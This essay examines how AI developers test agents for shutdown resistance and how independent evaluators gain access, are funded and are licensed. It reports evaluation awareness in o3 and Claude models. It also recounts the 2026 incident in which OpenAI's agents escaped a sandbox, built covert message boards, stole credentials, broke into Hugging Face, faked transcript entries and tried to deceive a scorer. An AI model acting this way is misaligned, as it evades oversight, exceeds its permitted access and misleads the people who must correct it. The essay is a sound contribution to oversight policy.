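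Cost limits how many long tests a developer can run. Repeating a ten-minute job thousands of times is easy to automate, but repeating an overnight job that often is expensive, even if many runs happen at once. The British institute's early account described a staged approach, in which slower, more intensive tests follow if quick automated ones find something concerning. A developer could screen for shutdown resistance on short jobs and save the long ones for models or situations that looked suspicious.

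### Why real use differs from the trials

The 3/n rule predicts future behaviour only if future runs resemble the trials, and they will almost certainly differ in when the agent is interrupted. Testers choose that point in advance, while operators often interrupt an agent because it is already doing something strange. Real stop orders will therefore be concentrated in runs where the agent has misunderstood its job or is working around a restriction, and where it may also be least likely to obey.

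Rare situations can also cause most of the failures. Suppose that 99% of real stop orders resemble the test, and the agent ignores 0.1% of them. The other 1% arrive during long jobs with several agents, and the agent ignores 20% of those. Its overall failure rate is about 0.3%, three times the rate found in the test, and two-thirds of the failures come from the untested situation. Running more trials of the original test would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but would not reveal this problem.

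Failures in real use may also happen together. If a company runs 1,000 copies of one agent and sends them all the same unclear order, they may all misread it in the same way. Statistically, this is closer to one trial than to 1,000. Evaluators can learn little from an average failure rate about the chance of losing control of many agents at once.

The AI Security Institute suggested testing again after significant updates, such as new tools, additional training for a specialised field or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once). Any of these could affect how a model responds to shutdown. For example, an agent that obeyed shutdown instructions when it could only edit files may behave differently once it can schedule its own future tasks.

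Records of real use can correct some of these errors. OpenAI looks for signs of misalignment in all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. A developer with such a system could report how often the model obeyed real stop orders. That would be better evidence than any staged test, but it would be available only after release, and the monitoring would have to detect the failures.

### Models that recognise a test

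Another difference is that the model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters most when the model behaves better as a result. According to Apollo Research, the system cards for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all describe cases in which a model speculated in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to measure how suspicion of being tested affected its rate of covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule and hides it. When they removed the passages about whether it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because these experiments changed o3's reasoning but not its task, they are good evidence that the suspicion itself affected behaviour.

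Those figures can't be applied directly to stop orders or to newer models, but they give an idea of how large the error could be. If a model failed 0.6% of shutdown tests, and suspecting a test lowered its failure rate by the same proportion, its rate without that suspicion would be 1.1%, which is over the limit in the example above.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that a model's written reasoning reveals only some of its awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in 0.8%. In a later analysis, using a tool that puts a model's internal states into words, Anthropic found unspoken signs of awareness 16% of the time. When the company suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some forms of misaligned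 behaviour became more common.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make bad behaviour look harmless. In the British simulations, GPT-6 Astra often appeared to know that its surroundings were not real, so its attacks may have been play-acting. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team (a group that tries to provoke failures), still found the attacks concerning. Jackson quotes him as explaining that the model was uncertain and that it also attacked "targets it stated were real".

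Evaluators can respond by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests and reporting those runs separately. They can make the scenario more realistic, for instance by building it from records of real work. They can also edit the reasoning or suppress the internal patterns, as in the experiments above, and see whether the model behaves worse. A cautious regulator could require the model to pass a shutdown test both with and without suppression.

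Apollo Research argues that evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs should now assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects their results. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access to a model's internals as the developer's own testers. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from this, but the results from Anthropic and OpenAI support its case. A test that doesn't account for evaluation awareness can still catch a model that openly resists shutdown, but a clean result is much harder to rely on, no matter how many trials were run.

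### Testing before internal use

Perhaps the best objection to pre-release testing is that it comes too late. By then, a developer's staff may have been using the model for months, often giving it access to the company's code and computers. An agent that ignores instructions to stop could do more damage there than at a customer's office.

The news site GMX reports that in 2026 OpenAI paused internal deployment of a new model that kept searching for ways around its restrictions. The company described some of the incidents as potentially "high severity". A test scheduled for the week of release would have come too late to prevent them.

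Developers can also require models to pass tests before internal deployment. In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company then required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and restricted their initial deployment before making them widely available to staff as coding agents. Its monitoring system alerts people who can stop a workload. A shutdown test would fit well among the alignment evaluations.

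OpenAI introduced these checks because of Astra's hacking ability and the break-in at Hugging Face. The company decides what the evaluations contain and could drop them. Section 164 in Massachusetts would come closer to imposing a legal duty. Developers' risk reports would have to cover internal models that are materially more capable than anything they have released, and outside evaluators would get access to a developer's most capable models. But a developer could start using a model internally before any evaluator had seen it.

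Writing a workable rule for internal testing is hard because internal use has no obvious starting date. Training produces many snapshots, and researchers try some of them for an afternoon. Requiring 3,000 trials of each would slow research for little benefit. It would be better to base the requirement on what the model can access. A snapshot in a sealed environment might need no shutdown test, one with access to company systems might need a short automated test, and one that staff across the company can run unattended might need the full test. The British institute has proposed a broadly similar approach, with tests at intervals across a model's life, including when a model in training outperforms the previous best.

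A developer can also pause before training a model. On 18 August OpenAI said it was holding off on its largest planned training run while it checked that the resulting model would behave as expected, according to B360's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* (2026). At that point there is no finished model to interrupt, so the developer has to extrapolate from smaller or older ones. Once the new model exists, the first test is risky. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the isolated machine and the separate off switch have to be ready before the first trial.

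## What independent evaluators do and what access they get

Independent evaluators exist because a developer can run every test described so far and still give outsiders no way to check the results. They run new tests, check the developer's own tests, and investigate incidents. Each job needs different access, so an evaluator with enough access to test a model may know little about how the developer tested it.

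*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the functions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gave outside assessors in a 2025 report on third-party assessment. These are confirming that a developer's evaluations are sound, applying independent methods to its safety claims, and adding skills or staff that it lacks. The Forum sees this work as a complement to internal testing. Its members stand to benefit from that view, but outsiders seldom know a model as well as the people who trained it.

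New tests can reveal behaviour that the developer never looked for. If a company has only interrupted its agent during ten-minute jobs, an outside evaluator can interrupt it during overnight ones. Apollo Research ran new tests on the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and the British institute did so in its simulations with GPT-6 Astra.

Checking a developer's reported results depends more on the developer's records than on the model. Suppose a company reports no shutdown resistance in 300 runs. A checker would ask for the transcripts, the scoring rules and any discarded runs, and might find that the company had counted requests for more time as obedience. Some checks are much more limited. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from 2025 in which OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did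 not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance has some value because a false one would embarrass the company, but METR could not verify it without seeing those results.

An investigation starts from an unplanned event, so the investigator cannot choose the scenario and has to work from whatever logs survive. The developer may also have changed the model since the event or restricted access to it. The Forum did not include investigation in its list of functions.

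### What each kind of access can answer

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define "appropriate". It accepts methods that are "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues propose a taxonomy with an access level for each of these three categories. They wrote it for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it also works for tests of self-preservation.

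| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Inputs and outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | A partial view of the internals, and further training on the evaluator's data | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, white-box | A full view of the internals, and the ability to change them | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

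An evaluator who can only send ordinary queries can measure how often a model stops when told to, in the situations the evaluator has thought of. Palisade's quiz needed only this kind of access. An evaluator without early access can run such a test only on the commercial version, after the developer has decided to release it.

Testing a version without safeguards shows how much of the good behaviour comes from the model itself. Developers add filters to their products, and a filter might end a run before the agent reaches its shutdown script. Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. If that version resists shutdown and the public one does not, the obedience probably depends on safety training that a customer might weaken with further training. However, the evaluator should not report the helpful-only version's rate of shutdown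 resistance as the product's rate, because nobody sells that version.

Visible reasoning helps evaluators tell a model's confusion from a drive to finish, as it did in Google DeepMind's copy of the quiz, and it can show that the model suspects it is being tested. Proposals differ on who should see it. Charnock and colleagues include raw reasoning in the lowest of three access levels, while Hurel and colleagues adopt the same levels but put it in the middle one.

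Access to a model's internals can show how close an obedient model came to resisting. Suppose an agent that has just received a stop order has a one in a thousand chance of opening the shutdown script instead. An evaluator who sees only outputs would need thousands of runs to measure that chance. An evaluator who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text might see it directly. But those probabilities cover a single step, after one particular line of reasoning, and a long job contains many steps, so evaluators still need full runs, though perhaps fewer.

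The evaluator can also check the model's internal states, called activations, for signs that it has recognised a test. Another method is to train the model further and see whether shutdown resistance returns. If a few hundred examples of persistent behaviour are enough to bring it back, the developer had probably suppressed the tendency without removing it.

Evaluators who have information about training can tell whether a model scored well because it had practiced on similar tests. An outsider who did not know that Anthropic had trained a model on near-copies of its blackmail test, for example, could easily have misread the model's score. Training records can also show whether the developer rewarded agents for continuing regardless of the consequences. Evaluators also need time with staff, who can explain how they selected a set of transcripts or why they changed a scenario halfway through.

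### The argument for deeper access and the fear of leaks

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own testers. At a minimum, it asks for the model's raw reasoning and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. It also asks for any method the developer uses to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Under its proposal, a developer could offer less only by showing that outsiders don't need the access or that an alternative works equally well. Apollo is concerned about evaluation awareness, and also that safety training may teach a model to hide a goal without removing it. Such a model would stop on command in every test an outsider could run through ordinary queries.

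Apollo calls its list white-box access and says evaluators need it for state-of-the-art tests of loss of control. In the taxonomy above, "state of the art" corresponds only to grey-box access. The disagreement is partly about labels, because Charnock and colleagues count reading activations and training on custom data as grey-box. Of Apollo's main requests, only changing the model's internal states clearly belongs in the taxonomy's top level. Apollo would like governments to issue guidelines that settle how much access the Code requires.

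Developers have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Ordinary queries carry some risk too. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to copy its models' abilities. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator could work out a model's size and design from the probabilities the model assigns to words, and that evaluators who work for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how between them.

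In a report for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, Hurel and colleagues rate each type of access as low, medium or high for each security risk. They rate reading a model's internals as high for theft. Changing those internals is the riskiest type of access overall, with high ratings for tampering, defeating safeguards and misuse. Apollo's requests to train models and alter their internal states both involve this type of access.

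The taskforce recommends controlling access more carefully instead of refusing it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators work through an interface, or bring them into a secure room. It can issue accounts that expire automatically, log every session and limit each evaluator to what the test requires. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and forbid them from using a model's outputs to build a copy of it. For the longer term, the taskforce wants developers and evaluators to agree on common terms for access levels, develop shared standards for granting and revoking access, and revise both as they learn from incidents.

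These controls address much of the objection. Changing a model's internals is most dangerous when the change can reach customers, which cannot happen when an evaluator works on a separate copy inside the developer's systems. The risk ratings deserve some caution, though. Google supported the project, and the taskforce based the ratings on published incidents and the views of 39 experts, some from frontier developers. It concedes that some of the threats are hypothetical. The taskforce also declines to say how much access is sufficient, so a developer could adopt every control in the report and still limit evaluators to ordinary queries.

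Security work also takes staff time, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a separate obstacle. They suggest that companies appoint one person to manage outside evaluations, and use common standards so that they don't have to negotiate every engagement from scratch.

### How long evaluators get

Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, and that the British institute and Apollo had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 in summer 2025, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in 2026.

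In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have and find obvious problems. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build software around the model or repeat tests that went wrong. These limits would tend to rule out the most informative work on shutdown resistance. An evaluator could run a standard quiz on Monday, but might not discover until Friday that the stop order in a shutdown test was ambiguous, too late to rewrite it and start again.

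More computing power helps with only part of this problem. Repeating an eight-hour job 3,000 times takes 24,000 hours of agent time. To finish in one week, an evaluator would have to run about 143 agents around the clock, while finishing in four weeks would require about 36. A developer can make the faster schedule possible by allowing enough agents to run at once. But people still need days to read the results, notice anything odd and decide what to try next.

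Longer windows may also delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the evaluators' results describe a version it never releases, as happened with Apollo's test of Opus 4. A developer could reduce this mismatch by giving evaluators an early snapshot to build their tests on and a few days to repeat them on the final version.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

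The most detailed outside investigation so far followed an escape from a test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The company had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in an isolated sandbox and to install any software it needed through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

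According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been misusing Artifactory since May. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note there for others: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

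On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within a day or so, agents had built a new message board out of folder names and found another way onto the internet.

On 10 July one agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face and posted them for the others. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, and later they ran their own commands on the servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production workers (the processes that handle its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

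Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also attacked OpenAI, gaining administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and reaching credentials for several internal systems.

This was a containment failure, not a shutdown test. The published accounts do not describe agents ignoring an order to stop. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but METR does not know why and thinks an outside process probably killed them. The incident therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents resist shutdown. It does show what a large group of agents did when they could not complete their tasks as instructed, and how much an outside investigator could find out afterwards.

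### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they worked there for six days in total between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

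The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and the company soon added another 200. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They failed for most of the messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators identified the agent behind 99 of 100 sampled messages.

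The same method would be useful whenever a company chooses the records that an outsider sees. The extra time also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts.

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

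Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. To prove a break-in, an agent must submit a secret code, and the agents worked out how to calculate these codes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood investigator's summary, reports that they had this cheat, which worked on every task, within four hours.

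The agents could have submitted the codes and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to search their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI was not using one. The agents spent the following days trying to deceive the nonexistent scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

The investigation changed the public account of the agents' motive. OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap.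 The difference matters because a company that believed its agents were after solutions might only hide the solutions better, which would have done little to deter most of these agents.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, though the same agent had found the stolen credentials and designed the malicious dataset. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

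The evidence that bears on self-preservation mostly points away from a drive to survive. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help the others. One told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The agent that had started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. These agents often believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. Even so, an agent that valued its continued operation above everything would not have volunteered. The agents' persistence in seeking a passing score, for themselves or for the group, explains the behaviour better.

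### What the investigation could not settle

The three investigators had to rely on AI for most of the reading because they had six days and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

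In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR found no sign that the analysts were lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. An investigator could reduce this risk by having a different company's model read a sample of the same transcripts.

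The agents had also tampered with the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked results, in which an agent appeared to run one command but something else happened. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, though a more skilful fake would have been harder to spot. For a later investigation to succeed, a developer has to keep its logs where agents cannot alter them.

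Because the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, they could read raw reasoning that the company would probably not have shared elsewhere. This is close to the secure access that the RUSI taskforce recommends. But the investigators could not check the transcripts when they added examples to their report after leaving, so they marked several passages as uncertain. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased others.

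OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. As a partial safeguard, METR included a statement on the first page about whether the redactions had hidden anything important. METR said they had not, apart from cases noted in the text. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when access depends on an invitation.

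The agreed scope was a more serious limit. METR could answer seven questions about the models, their instructions, and how the agents reasoned, cooperated and hid their actions. The questions covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own 37-page report covered the events before and after that period.

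METR could not examine the message boards in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its response. It also could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. Those last two questions are important because, according to OpenAI's report, the research model had trained during the period when agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet. It may have learned in training that these tricks worked, but METR was not free to investigate this.

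As a result, outsiders investigated the agents, and OpenAI investigated its own conduct. In its report, OpenAI is fairly frank about the June alert and concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. But no independent investigator asked the on-call staff why they let the run continue, or what they would have needed to see to stop it. For anyone designing a shutdown procedure, the staff's decision is at least as important as the agents' reasoning. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident, and a court may examine that decision more closely.

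Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One argued that a report the company could redact "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The same commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and suggested making investigations compulsory above a set level of severity. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice given METR more time and data, and that the result was much better than a company report alone. Both sides have a point, since METR corrected the account of the motive and found extensive tampering, which is more than a public relations exercise would produce, but it worked within limits that OpenAI had set.

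According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. Logs would help, but investigators also need access to the model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant METR could not rerun the evaluation without the impossible tasks, or with a clear order to stop, to see whether the agents would have obeyed.

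## Who chooses, pays and licenses evaluators

OpenAI chose which questions METR could answer about the Hugging Face break-in and kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI did not pay METR, but an unpaid evaluator still risks not being invited back, and that risk can influence it even if the company makes no threat.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Lost Coast Outpost reports. Evaluators also tell Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handles much of California's AI legislation, that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to the outlet's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

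This pressure can skew a report even if every sentence in it is true. If a model ignores 30 of an evaluator's 1,000 stop orders, the evaluator could write that the model ignored 3% of them, or that it obeyed 97% and that most failures came in unusually hard scenarios. Both could be accurate, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to choose the second. It may also use its few days to run tests that are less likely to embarrass the company.

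METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute are funded differently. METR took no fee from OpenAI but used its free computing credits. Anthropic hired Apollo to test Claude Opus 4, which gave Apollo a financial interest in keeping Anthropic as a customer. Taxpayers fund the British institute. All three still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Although the institute doesn't depend on developers for money, in September it reportedly faced losing access to new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Public funding therefore removes only part of the conflict of interest, and it can expose evaluators to political pressure instead, a concern about CAISI now that its staff report to the White House.

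Turning down a developer's help is also expensive. A nonprofit that bought its own credits would have spent about $400,000 on METR's investigation alone, and would still have needed OpenAI's permission to begin.

A developer can gain a further advantage by watching the evaluator work. Evaluators usually reach a model through the company's servers, where staff may be able to read every query. Once an evaluator has used a secret set of stop orders, the company could train its next model on them. *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as well as developers, and that without it outsiders will struggle to trust an evaluation's independence or its results. A contract could forbid the company to read the queries or train on them, but the evaluator would have trouble checking that it complied.

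### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports on 2 October that some of the material in dispute may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

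A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not explain what the information was.

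The researchers set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

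These accounts conflict over motive, but both could be right about some of the facts. An employee can break a confidentiality policy while sincerely believing he is doing his job. A company has good reasons to control what its staff tell an evaluator, particularly one that also works with competitors. But a vague charge of mishandling information is hard to answer in public. Unless OpenAI describes the material and the policy, outsiders can't tell whether the punishment fitted the conduct.

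Whoever is right, an engineer who might have explained to METR why the company left 40 runs out of a shutdown test may now send the question to a lawyer. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to outside evaluators. Legislators could protect employees who answer questions within an evaluation's agreed scope, and require evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. Staff would then know what they may discuss, and the company would have a clear rule to enforce.

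### What California has enacted

SB 53 originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in response to opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They returned to the subject a year later, and on 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors.

The first, SB 813, creates a category of independent verification organizations, which the state designates for their demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing assessment methods. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on their selection and regulation. The agency must convene working groups on standards and procedures and report their findings to the legislature. Each designated organization must also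 report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. It bars anyone not registered from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, and Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

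Neither law requires developers to hire an evaluator, so a developer can still decline outside testing for shutdown resistance. California will have a list of qualified organisations before it has any rule requiring their use.

Much also depends on details the agency has yet to settle, such as what would make an organisation lose its status. A June 2026 draft of SB 813 shows what the rules might contain. It would have required a new state commission to develop procedures for suspending auditors that took into account failures to follow standards, misrepresentations in reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, and conduct that casts doubt on their integrity or competence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists AI safety groups among that draft's supporters and technology trade associations among its opponents. Legislators later removed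 the commission and gave its work to the agency.

### Proposals and rules elsewhere

New York has a more detailed proposal. Senator Gounardes introduced *S. 10373* (New York State Senate, 2026) in May 2026, and A11636 is its companion in the Assembly. Under the bill, a large frontier developer would hire an outside verifier every year to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The verifier would also look for vague passages in the framework, improper redactions, and public statements about catastrophic risk that contradict the verifier's findings.

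The check for vague passages could be useful for shutdown testing. If a framework promised only to "assess controllability", a verifier might find no breach but could report that the company's promise is too vague to tell what it has to do. The verifier would not have to run its own tests.

The bill deals with the conflict of interest in two stages. At first, the developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other, and it could not make payment depend on the result. From 2029, it would have to choose a state-accredited verifier. The state office could revoke accreditation, set how much access developers must give, and bar a verifier's staff from moving to a frontier developer for a time. The last power matters because an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a motive to be lenient, which rules about fees would not remove.

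Most of the verifier's work would stay private. The developer would keep the full report for five years and show it to the state office or the attorney general if they asked. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days, leaving out anything that would endanger trade secrets or security. A developer that broke these rules could be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

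Illinois has enacted a law requiring yearly audits, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent auditors, and Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code also requires developers to give outside evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). The developer first decides whether an exception applies, and it selects the evaluator. The AI Office can question either choice, but the Code has no licensing system for establishing who is qualified.

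### Letting officials assign the evaluator

All these rules let the developer choose any eligible evaluator. Accreditation can keep out incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still look for the most accommodating one that is accredited. Evaluators would know this, which might give them an incentive to be lenient.

The expert panel that reported to Newsom in November recommended that California license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. It also asked the state to consider having officials assign evaluations, so that companies no longer hire their own auditors. An evaluator could then write a harsh report without risking its next assignment. Companies would still pay for the evaluations, and the panel suggested a surcharge on their fees to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster.

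A pooled fund would be another way to make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, providing the first money. No single company could punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. But the companies might still collectively want mild evaluations, so the fund would need managers from outside the industry. The fund also would not guarantee evaluators access to the companies' models.

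Some researchers want evaluators to work inside the companies. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter on embedded evaluation that called for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. An embedded evaluator could follow a model from training through internal deployment and ask staff the same day why they had let a suspicious run continue, whereas METR had to reconstruct the July break-in from logs weeks later.

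On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which combines this idea with state assignment by placing state-assigned evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research (Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026)). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. He reports that California's attorney general is a co-sponsor and that several OpenAI employees have welcomed it. However, a draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed testing rules.

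An evaluator who is embedded with the same engineers for two years may start to see the company's problems as they do. Rotating evaluators would reduce this risk, but the company would lose them just as they came to understand its systems. The risk is smaller when the state assigns evaluators, because the company can't reward a friendly one by renewing the contract.

Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes terms for this that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. An evaluator would get access to the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, then publish a review of the report. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise write freely, including about the developer's conduct during the review. These terms are more favorable to evaluators than those METR accepted from OpenAI,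 but the developer would still choose its evaluator.

### What financial auditing shows

Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. Transparency Coalition points out that accounting firms stake their reputations on every set of accounts they approve, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron.

The Enron example also counts against relying on reputation. Andersen approved the accounts despite the great damage this could do, and later did, to its name. Enron paid it large fees, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. The partners who dealt with Enron wanted to keep the client, and damage to the firm's name seemed a remote risk.

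Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but a listed company's independent directors now hire the auditor, and the auditor may not sell that client most kinds of consulting. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. The table compares this system with the arrangements for AI.

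| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who can discipline the evaluator | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
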